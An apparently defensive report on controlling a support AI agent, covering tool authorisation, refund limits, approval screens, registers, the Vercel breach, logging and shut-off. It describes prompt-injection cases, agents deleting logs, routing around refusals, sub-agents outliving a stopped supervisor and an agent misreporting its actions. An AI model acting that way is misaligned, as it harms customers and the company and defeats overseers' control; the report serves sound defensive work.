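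| Framework | What limits a call by default | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain/LangGraph | The tool must exist, and its input usually has to have the right format | Whether these values are acceptable |
| LlamaIndex | The tool must exist | Whether these values are acceptable |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | The developer's list of permitted actions and the rights of the Stripe key | Whether this amount, customer or payment is acceptable |

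All three provide capability gating, and none provides per-call authorisation by default. Some details could mislead a developer. LangChain can notify the developer's code about a tool call, but the code's return value does not reliably stop the call. If a model tries to call a tool that doesn't exist, LlamaIndex reports this to the model and raises no security alert.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a scripted call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's, and LangChain ran it against a mock payment system. This tested the framework, but because the call was scripted, it doesn't show how often a model would make such a call. Mellafe Zuvic's tests of 27 models suggest that some often make unauthorised calls.

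Dantuluri and Sundi reached a similar result for a partly different set. They tested LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits on delegated authority in any of them. The Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules go further by tying each token to one server, but they do not narrow authority when one agent delegates to another. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product for limiting delegated authority. This commercial interest matters less here than it would in a survey of customers, because anyone can check their reading of the public code.

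Mellafe Zuvic does not call the gap a vulnerability, because the framework makers leave this check to the developer and don't claim to provide it. The audit could not cover any checks Stripe runs on its own servers. An assessor can test a particular assistant by connecting it to a stand-in payment system and sending it a correctly formatted refund request that names a forbidden account. If the refund goes through, the assistant has no per-call authorisation check on the account.

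### How ScopeGate decides

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools and decides on each call in five steps:

1. **Scope.** If the policy does not list the tool, refuse.
2. **Authorisation.** If a restricted value, such as an account number, is not on its approved list, refuse.
3. **Money ceiling.** If the amount is not an ordinary number between zero and the limit, refuse.
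4. **Idempotency.** If the call needs a key that prevents the same payment from running twice, and the key is missing, refuse.
5. **Default deny.** Allow the call only if it has passed every earlier step, and treat any error as a refusal.

No model takes part in the decision. The approved lists and limits must come from people, with no model output feeding into them, even indirectly. Otherwise, an email that changes the account in a call could also add that account to the approved list. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows the risk of relying on model output in a related experiment. A model sorted tools into categories such as "send" and "delete" so that users could ban a whole category. In simulated bans, 14% of the tools that belonged to a banned category got through.

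| Test of ScopeGate | Calls | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared attempts to disguise a forbidden call, for example with look-alike characters | 48 | 0 allowed |
| Unauthorised calls from an attacking model that received the reason for each refusal | 29 | 0 allowed |
| Legitimate calls | 10 | 0 refused |

One person wrote both the program and the tests, and the payments were mock ones. The figure for legitimate calls is the weakest. None of the ten was wrongly refused, but the true rate of wrong refusals could still be as high as about 26%, which a support department would soon notice. The 48 disguised calls were chosen by hand, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. They did show that even a short fixed rule needs testing, because in an early version the special value "not a number" passed a simple comparison with the ceiling.

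ScopeGate's design is a better reason to use this kind of check than its scores are, because comparing an account with a list gives the same result however persuasive the email was. But the comparison protects only payments that pass through it. Cline's unauthorised release went out through an old token that bypassed the approval step. The case helper's program must therefore hold no other credential that the payment system accepts.

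Surapani and colleagues describe a trade-off in where to put the check. A check close to the model has more information about the task but is easier to bypass than one close to the resource, which may receive only a login and an amount. The case helper can have checks in both places: its own program can check the refund against the button the staff member pressed, and the payment system can enforce the amount and the destination.

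### A refund rule for the case helper

The company could let the agent pay refunds under this rule:

- Each refund is at most $50.
- The money goes only to the original payment method.
- The agent pays at most 20 refunds a day, counted across all 40 staff.

The company can then lose at most 20 × $50 = $1,000 a day through the tool, even if the model follows every hostile email it reads. At the invented rate of 36 hostile emails a year, and with a model that follows 1% of them, the expected loss is at most 0.36 × $50 = $18 a year. But a persistent attacker with several customer accounts could take $1,000 every day until somebody noticed. Fraud that went unnoticed over a three-day weekend would cost up to $3,000, so the company should also have an alert for when the agent nears its daily limit.

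To enforce the rule, the refund tool should accept only an order number and an amount. The payment system should look up the original payment method itself, so the fraudster in the earlier example has nowhere to enter an account. The payment system should also keep the daily count and reserve a place in it before paying each refund, because otherwise two simultaneous calls could both be counted as the twentieth refund. Refunds on any one order must never add up to more than the customer paid. Without that limit, a customer could collect $50 on a $10 order 20 times in a day.

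The daily cap can inconvenience honest customers. Once the agent has paid 20 refunds, staff have to pay the rest by hand, and an attacker could use up the allowance on purpose. That is still much better than an open-ended loss.

### What a rule on values misses

The refund rule cannot tell whether the company owes the money, so a false report of a missing parcel can still satisfy every limit.

Emails are harder to control. Suppose the company restored the email tool but limited it to messages to the customer in the open case. A message to the right address could still include another customer's details, a link to a fraudulent site or a promise of $500 in compensation. The program could refuse links to outside sites, or let the model fill in only a few fields of an approved template, but it could not reliably detect a false statement in ordinary prose.

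Rules applied to one call at a time also miss harm that builds up over several calls. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send summary totals, and nothing else, to an outside auditor. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, but the file contains data the user told the agent not to send.

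To catch this, a check needs a record of what went into the file. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that keeps one, and it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. When they let it block actions, the share of unsafe attempts that took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0% for one agent. But the monitor can check only the events it records. Surapani and colleagues describe a case that would be even harder to catch, in which an assistant with permitted access to a calendar, locations and emails may infer relationships that none of these sources discloses on its own.

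### What an approver has to see

When the content can't be checked with a rule, the company can ask a person to decide, but that person can judge only what the screen shows. A prompt like "The assistant wants to issue a refund. Allow?" leaves out nearly everything relevant to that decision.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who made 12 decisions each. Half of the requests broke the user's stated limits.

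| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact values as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original limits and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the overall consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

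Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The gain from rearranging it is uncertain, because the plausible range for the difference between the last two screens includes zero. Better screens also made people refuse slightly more of the legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, the volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were probably more alert than staff would be, since every second request they saw was unsafe.

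The best screen followed four rules:

- It quotes the user's original limits word for word.
- It shows the tool and values that the program has recorded, never the agent's own description of them, and the person has to decide again if a value changes.
- It states the combined effect of the action and the earlier steps.
- It links that statement to the evidence and shows where evidence is missing.

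Surapani and colleagues would also show the reviewer which sources influenced the request and offer choices besides yes and no, such as a smaller amount. For a refund above $50, the case helper's screen could show the order's price, any earlier refunds on it, the carrier's delivery record and the email that asked for the money. The staff member could then approve the refund once, reduce it or refuse it.

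### How many decisions a person can make

Each staff member already reviews about 25 drafts a day. If the agent makes six tool calls per case and the company wants a person to approve each call, each staff member will have to make about 150 decisions a day.

The median decision on Hossain and colleagues' best screen took 33 seconds. At that rate, 25 decisions take about 14 minutes and 150 take about 83 minutes. Reading a customer's email and a full draft would take longer. Using the shortest prompt would cut the 83 minutes to about 41, but with that prompt the volunteers approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the 150 decisions would also be pointless, because a person has little to judge when the agent opens the case they have just asked it to summarise.

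### How often people approve

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in the company's coding agent, up from the 93% reported in Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion*. Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also describes *approval fatigue*, in which people pay less attention to what they approve after many prompts.

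A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%. They caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An employee with 150 approvals a day would reach 50 prompts a third of the way through the day's approvals.

An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands, and its performance did not decline. Anthropic was arguing for its own automatic mode, and the test concerned software commands rather than customers' refunds, so the gap may be smaller elsewhere. A classifier can flag requests for closer attention but, like a filter on incoming text, it should not replace the fixed limit on refunds.

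Yan's study suggests that spotting a doubtful request is not enough if a person then approves it. In the study, 113 people without a software background spent a simulated day with an assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked.

| How the study handled permission | Excessive actions approved when the assistant asked |
|---|---|
| The person decided on every action | 40.3% |
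| A model referred doubtful actions to the person | 46.1% |
| The person set a rule for each kind of action in advance | 66.8% |

The reviewing model referred all seven excessive actions to people, who then approved nearly half of them. The people who wrote their own rules chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. They may have felt they had already dealt with the risk, though Yan did not test that explanation.

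These percentages overstate the danger a little, because not every excessive action was harmful. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 88.2% of the people who decided on every action approved it. Excluding that call, their approval rate falls from 40.3% to 32.4%, which is still high for actions such as reading private messages or posting publicly that the user is away.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 real-world reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it named a script but did not say what the script would do.

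Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. A company should therefore not treat a long run of approvals as a reason to give an agent more freedom. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued with another approach. After a refusal, the program should also block other tools that could produce the same effect during the same task.

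These results fit AI Now's warning that tired approvers add little protection, and they also show that people do better with fewer decisions and more information. By Hossain and colleagues' figures, a person stops about half to three-quarters of unsafe requests. By contrast, a payment system with no field for a different recipient stops every attempt to name one.

### Which actions deserve a person's decision

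*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) proposes an order of checks that limits how many decisions a person has to make. The program first blocks actions the rules forbid, then allows low-risk ones, and sends only the rest to a person. It classes actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. Surapani and colleagues would ask for fresh approval for messages to outsiders, permission changes, payments, deletions and software releases.

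For the case helper, the company could divide the work like this:

| Action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the open case and that customer's record | A rule allows it | The member of staff already has access, and nothing leaves the company |
| Refund up to $50 to the original payment method | A rule allows it, up to 20 a day | The daily loss has a limit |
| Refund above $50 | A person with refund rights decides | The amount is larger, and the facts may need judgement |
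| Reply to a customer | The person who reads the draft presses "send" | Nobody can recall a disclosure, and a rule cannot judge prose |
| Open another customer's record or refund another account | A rule refuses it | The agent's job never requires it |

Small refunds are the only case where this division is less strict than Surapani and colleagues advise. The exception is reasonable because the cap limits the loss and the company can often recover a payment. Messages, including those to colleagues, deserve more caution than their cost suggests, as Meta learned when its agent posted an answer that nobody had approved. If 20 refunds a day exceeded $50 (an invented figure), each staff member would see one about every two days, in addition to 25 drafts.

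For longer tasks, a company can ask users to approve one plan instead of many individual steps. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) gives the example of the coding agent Devin, which asks for approval of its plan and later of the proposed code. Hyrax reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject many plans because the work looks poor rather than dangerous, but the high rejection rate suggests that they read the plans. Approving a plan protects the company only if the program then enforces it, as plan-first designs do.

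The company also has to decide what happens when nobody answers. The case helper's program should let an unanswered refund request expire, because the case stays open and staff can still refund the customer manually.

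## Keep the agent owned, recorded and revocable

A refund limit protects the company only while somebody maintains it. Staff change jobs and suppliers add features, so an agent that kept within its limits at first may have a new tool and no owner six months later. The case helper therefore needs a named owner, an entry in a register, a written statement of what it may do, a review before it gets any new tool or data source, an expiry date, and a tested shut-off procedure.

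### A register that controls access

A spreadsheet of agents helps an assessor, but it doesn't stop anyone from running an unlisted agent. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber-security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US recommend that an organisation keep a trusted register, regularly compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't in the register.

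The case helper's token server could enforce this by checking the register before it issues a task token and refusing if there is no current entry. If nobody renewed the case helper before its expiry date, it would stop receiving tokens, and the 40 staff who use it would soon ask who was responsible for it.

Here is a sample entry for the redesigned case helper, with the limited refund tool restored. The names and dates are invented.

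| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Maria Lopez, head of support; deputy: Tom Berg |
| Remit | Summarises the case a member of staff has opened, drafts a reply for them to send, and pays refunds they have started |
| Users | 40 support staff |
| Tools | Read case, read customer record, search documents, issue refund |
| Data | The open case, that customer's record and the internal documents |
| Untrusted content | Customers' emails, delivery instructions in records, text copied into documents, pasted text |
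| Limits outside the model | $50 per refund without approval, original payment method only, 20 refunds a day |
| Worst effect without a person's approval | $1,000 a day in refunds that nobody owes |
| Credentials | Its own identity and ten-minute task tokens; no other login that the payment system accepts |
| Other agents it can call | None |
| Last injection test | 1 December 2026, with the model version and results on file |
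| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 |
| Shut-off | Owner, deputy or on-call engineer; in the test of 1 December, every system refused its calls within ten minutes |

The owner should be someone who is accountable for the support department's work and can switch the agent off, not simply the developer who connected it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, recommends linking each agent's identity to a named person who oversees its configuration and behaviour. When the owner leaves or changes jobs, the company should transfer the agent to a new owner the same day or suspend it.

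An employee who connects an outside tool to a work account will probably not add it to the register. To find such tools, the company has to compare the register with existing lists of service accounts, tokens that staff have created, OAuth grants in its email and document system, and agents on each supplier's administration page.

### Review changes before they take effect

Each new tool or data source can change what the whole agent can do, so the reviewer should compare it with everything already in the entry. Suppose staff ask for the web tool back so that the case helper can check parcel-tracking pages. The agent has four kinds of untrusted text and one outward tool, which makes four pairs. The web tool would add a fifth kind of text and, because it sends data out, a second outward tool, making 5 × 2 = 10 pairs. The refund rule would cover the new pair from web pages to refunds, but nothing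 would check the five pairs that end in a web request. The reviewer should refuse the change until something does. A tool that could open only the carrier's tracking page for the order in the case might be acceptable.

A review should also cover changes that nobody at the company requested. An update can add actions to a connector, so the case helper's program should load only the four tools in the register and report any others to the owner. When the company removes a feature, the reviewer should confirm that the company has also withdrawn the matching permission.

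### The Vercel and Context.ai breach

A breach at the hosting company Vercel in April 2026 began with an AI tool that an employee had connected to a work account. Context.ai had released the tool, AI Office Suite, for individuals in June 2025. Its AI agents helped users build presentations, documents and spreadsheets, and users could let the agents act in their other applications. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but its settings appear to have let the employee grant these permissions within the company's Google Workspace, which provides email and documents.

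In March 2026, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. Trend Micro, a security company, traces the intrusion to an infection in about February with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals login details. SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) adds that the infection reportedly began when a Context.ai employee downloaded a cheat for the game Roblox. Neither Vercel nor Context.ai mentions the malware in its notice, so its role is less certain than the rest of this account.

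Context.ai brought in the security company CrowdStrike, notified one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the cloud environment. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. One of those tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's Google Workspace.

According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker reached an internal environment and listed and decrypted *environment variables*, settings in which Vercel's customers often store passwords and keys for other services. The attacker got variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive", an option that prevents anyone from reading a variable's value later.

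Vercel first identified a small group of affected customers and later found a few more accounts. It confirmed with GitHub, Microsoft and others that the attacker had not altered the software packages Vercel publishes. According to The Hacker News, someone using the name ShinyHunters claimed responsibility and offered the stolen data for $2 million. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October, almost six months after disclosing it.

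This was token theft, not prompt injection. Neither company describes any planted text, and the attacker could use a copied token without misleading a model. Arcade.dev, a software vendor, also rules out prompt injection and a fault in a language model. An injection filter or a plan-first design would have made no difference. The case shows excess authority and missing governance. The AI product mattered because an assistant needs lasting permission to act in someone's applications, and its maker stores many people's tokens in one place.

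### The broad grant and the path beyond it

Jared Atkinson, SpecterOps' chief technology officer, wants companies to map where each connection to an outside tool leads and remove the paths that end somewhere critical. He relies on the *Clean Source Principle*, which states that a resource is only as secure as everything that has control over it. Once the employee had connected the tool, the safety of Vercel's Google Workspace depended partly on the computers of Context.ai's staff. Atkinson accepts that a narrower grant than "Allow All" would have reduced the damage, but he thinks the employee's choice is the wrong level at which to analyse the problem.

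The breach had several links, and different people could have cut them:

| Link | What might have cut it | Who could have done so |
|---|---|---|
| An employee connects an outside tool to a work account | Approval by an administrator | Vercel |
| The tool receives "Allow All" permissions | A narrower grant | The employee, Vercel or Context.ai |
| An intruder copies the token | Better protection of stored tokens | Context.ai |
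| The copied token still works | Revocation in March, if the attacker had not used the token by then | Context.ai or Vercel |
| The Google account leads to the Vercel account | A further login check | Vercel |
| The Vercel account leads to an internal environment | Narrower access for the employee | Vercel |
| The variables decrypt to readable text | Marking them as sensitive | Vercel's customers, or Vercel through its default settings |

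The broad grant let the attacker in, and the path from the employee's account to customers' secrets determined how much the attacker could take. If the token had allowed edits only to files the employee had chosen, it probably would not have been enough to take over the account. But anyone who took over the account another way, such as through a fake login page, could have followed the same path. Vercel has since promised stronger defaults for environment variables, which would protect the last step of that path however an attacker gets in.

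SpecterOps sells software for mapping such paths, and Atkinson published his argument two days after the disclosure, but the argument's main steps agree with Vercel's own account. Vercel has not confirmed his statement that no identity team had mapped the connection, so that is harder to check. Context.ai's notice mentions the "Allow All" grant and Vercel's settings, while Vercel's notice mentions neither and traces the incident to Context.ai.

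A company should limit grants of access first. It can require an administrator to approve outside applications without knowing every access path, and can add each application to the register when it is approved. It should then trace the access path from each approved tool, as it would when listing an agent's effective authority.

The breach also shows a weakness in relying on suppliers for warnings. In March, Context.ai informed the one customer it knew was affected. Vercel wasn't a customer, and its employee had signed up on their own. A company with no record of a tool its employees use may not hear about a breach, and may not recognise the supplier's name if it does.

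### What the logs must connect

An investigator who finds a wrongful refund needs to trace the payment back to the person, the agent and the text that led to it. Reid and colleagues describe three ways to lose track of the responsible person: the agent uses a shared login, it serves several people without recording who requested each task, or the company has not linked the agent's identity to an owner. The original case helper had the first two faults, because 40 staff shared one service account and the receiving systems could not distinguish between them.

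The case helper's program should give each task a number and attach it to every record:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | The member of staff who pressed the refund button |
| Agent | The case helper's identity, the model version and the tool list |
| Task | Refund on this case, recorded before the model read anything |
| Sources | The customer's email, the customer's record and any documents, with their versions |
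| Action | The refund tool, the order number and $30 |
| Decision | Allowed by the refund rule, or approved by a named person |
| Result | The payment system's confirmation and transaction number |

The payment system should store the task number with each refund so that the company can check refunds against the program's log. A refund with no matching task in that log would suggest that someone had used the agent's credentials elsewhere. The program's log alone couldn't show this, because a thief with a stolen token doesn't use the program.

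An illegitimate action can also look legitimate in the log. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an attacker who uses a purchasing agent to change contracts and approve payments. Every entry shows the agent's trusted identity, which delays detection. The log should therefore record the task and the sources as well as the login.

The agent must not be able to change its own logs. In another of the agencies' examples, someone asks an agent that installs updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete a log.

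If the program stores the model's reasoning, investigators should treat it as a clue, not proof. Reid and colleagues note that a model's written reasoning may not match the strategy it actually follows. They also warn that when several agents contribute to an outcome, even a complete log may not show a single decisive step, because harm can arise from many individually reasonable actions. The company should therefore decide in advance who is accountable for the result.

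### Signs that an assistant has left its remit

The owner needs to know what normal work looks like before an alert can mean anything. For the case helper, these signs would deserve attention:

- **A mismatch between task and tool.** The agent requests a refund during a task that a member of staff started as a summary.
- **Repeated refusals.** The program blocks many calls from one case, or the agent tries another tool after each refusal.
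- **Unusual reading.** The agent asks for records of customers who do not appear in the open case.
- **A change in volume.** The agent normally pays 8 refunds a day but has paid 18 by ten in the morning.
- **A change in authority.** The live tool list or permissions differ from the register.
- **Activity without a user.** The agent's credentials work at night, when no member of staff has a case open.
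- **A difference between report and record.** The agent tells a staff member that it only drafted a reply, but the log contains a payment.

Most of these signs have innocent explanations. A faulty batch of products could produce 18 deserved refunds in a morning, and a customer might mention a relative's order. The agencies suggest that a program automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it detects unexpected behaviour. For the case helper, the program could suspend the refund tool but let summaries continue while the owner investigates. If the alarm were false, staff would have to issue a few refunds manually.

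### Stopping an agent and revoking its credentials

Switching off the case helper after a bad refund stops the program, but its credentials remain valid until they expire or someone revokes them. Context.ai closed the environment from which the intruder had stolen the tokens, but that could not cancel the copies the intruder already had. The company did not say in its statement whether or when anyone revoked the tokens.

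Revoking the credentials does not necessarily stop the program either. It may hold another login or have queued an action that another system will carry out later. Some systems check only a token's signature and expiry time, without contacting the server that issued it, so they would accept a revoked token until it expired. For the case helper's tokens, that would be at most ten minutes after revocation.

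| Operation | What it ends | What may continue |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the program | New decisions by the model | Use of copied tokens, queued actions, other agents |
| Revoke the credentials | Access through those credentials | The program itself, access through other logins |
| Delete the account or project | The company's use of it | Use of any secrets that someone copied from it |

Vercel warned its customers that deleting a project or an account does not remove the danger, because a stolen secret may still give access to their other systems. Customers should replace the secrets before deleting anything.

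Agents that start other agents need further measures. Reid and colleagues describe a supervising agent that has handed out tasks to others. Someone stops the supervisor, but the others keep running, invisible to the people in charge. The report suggests three controls:

- When the supervisor shuts down, it signals its sub-agents to shut down too.
- Each agent has a time limit and stops by itself when it runs out.
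- The platform limits how many agents can run at once and how many calls they can make.

The first control may fail because a supervisor that has crashed or come under an attacker's influence may never send the signal. The platform that runs the agents should therefore keep its own list of which agent started which, and stop all of them itself. The token server can also revoke every token that descends from the supervisor's. Sub-agents also have to check their permissions during a task, because one that checks only at the start may keep working for hours after the company has withdrawn its permissions.

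The case helper can't call other agents, so it is simpler to shut off. The company should still rehearse shutting it off, because the time this takes matters. If the original version had opened one customer record per second, it would have exposed 7,200 records during a two-hour shut-off.

### An incident in order

Suppose the owner sees several refunds that nobody owes, all from cases with similar emails. The company could respond in this order:

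1. **Block the effect.** Tell the payment system to refuse all refunds from the case helper. This works even if nobody yet knows whether the cause is a hostile email or a stolen token.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the logs, the conversations and the affected emails to a place the agent can't reach. If this would take more than a few minutes, do the next two steps first.
3. **Stop the agent.** Shut down the program, anything in its queue and any agents it has started.
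4. **Revoke its credentials.** Include old and unused ones, then try each in a harmless request to confirm that the service refuses it. Cline's team deleted the wrong token, and its exposed one kept working.
5. **Work out what happened.** Use the task numbers to find every refund, record and draft that the same text could have influenced. Compare the payment system's log with the program's.
6. **Remove the hostile text.** Search the internal documents and customer records for copies, because the agent could read them again after a restart.
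7. **Repair the damage and report it.** Recover payments where possible, correct any false messages, and notify customers and authorities where the law or a contract requires it.
8. **Restart under review.** Close the path, repeat the injection test, issue new credentials and have the owner approve a new register entry.

A company cannot stop a supplier's program when it uses an outside tool such as Context.ai's, so it should revoke the tool's OAuth grant in its own administration settings without waiting for the supplier. It should then check everything the connected account could access.

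### Claims about how common the problem is

SpecterOps claims that the "vast majority" of *non-human identities* (logins for programs and agents) have excessive privileges. It gives no sample, date or source, and it sells tools for finding such problems, so its claim is not a sound basis for a percentage. Parkinson and colleagues cite figures for cloud identities and GitHub workflows with clearer origins, but those figures don't cover AI agents, so they don't show how many agents lack an owner or a register entry.

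Unregistered agents would be hard to count with a survey, because security managers can't report agents they don't know about. The questions "Have you found an agent you did not approve?" and "Are you concerned about unapproved agents?" could also produce very different percentages, and a vendor could put either in a headline. Before using such a figure, a reader should find out who answered, who paid for the survey and the exact question.

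A company can get a better figure by counting its own agents. In an invented example, a search of grants, service accounts and tokens finds 50 agents, and the register lists 38 of them. The other 12, or 24%, are unregistered. The count of 12 is a minimum, since the search may have missed some.

### What official guidance asks for

Several public bodies published guidance in 2026, and much of it came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Some of NIST's recent publications use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a September executive order requires federal agencies to use that term.

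| Guidance | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's concept paper on agent identity | February | Questions about identifying agents, delegation, logging and revocation | Draft for comment |
| The six agencies' joint guidance | May | Registers, narrow privileges, monitoring, human approval and incident plans | Recommendations |
| NIST's guidelines on access tokens | September | Protecting tokens from theft and misuse | Final guidelines |
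| Incident practices from NIST and two other US agencies | October | Incidents while developers train and evaluate models | Voluntary |
| NIST's ten tenets for agent identity | October | Separate identities, temporary access, human involvement and secure records | Blog post |

The joint guidance announced on 1 May by CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, comes closest to a full programme for a company that uses agents, and is also the most restrictive. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access. The original case helper clearly falls outside those limits. The redesigned one is harder to judge, because it opens one customer's record at a time and can pay only small refunds, but customer records may still count as sensitive. A company that goes ahead should write down why it considers the remaining risk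 low.

NIST is working towards more detailed advice. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked how organisations should identify agents, trace their actions to a human's authorisation and revoke their keys. The paper proposed a project and set no requirements. It received more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

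In an August post, NIST warned against shared credentials, static tokens, overly broad access and too many approval requests (reported in Biometric Update's *NIST, European telcos converge on identity as foundation for agentic AI*). In September, NIST (2026) completed its guidelines on protecting access tokens, which are directly relevant to thefts like the one at Context.ai.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published on 27 October, sets out the ten tenets. According to Biometric Update's summary, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it; minimal, temporary and revocable access; and a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully satisfy every tenet, and a practical guide is still to come. A supplier that claims to comply with the tenets should therefore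 explain how it meets each one.

The October incident practices have a narrower audience: developers whose agents bypass controls during training or evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten practices in five phases, which are preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. The advice to confirm containment before an agent resumes work would suit any company, but the practices don't address the organisation that such an agent attacks. In the opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises them for this omission.

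None of these five documents by itself imposes a legal duty on a company like the case helper's, but other rules may. Privacy law may require a company that holds 200,000 customers' records to protect them and report a breach, and a customer's contract can make voluntary guidance binding. Some private standards also use the word "mandatory". For example, Reid and colleagues note that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, requires logs of the full chain of an agent's actions. That requirement applies to companies that choose to be certified or have promised a customer that they will comply.
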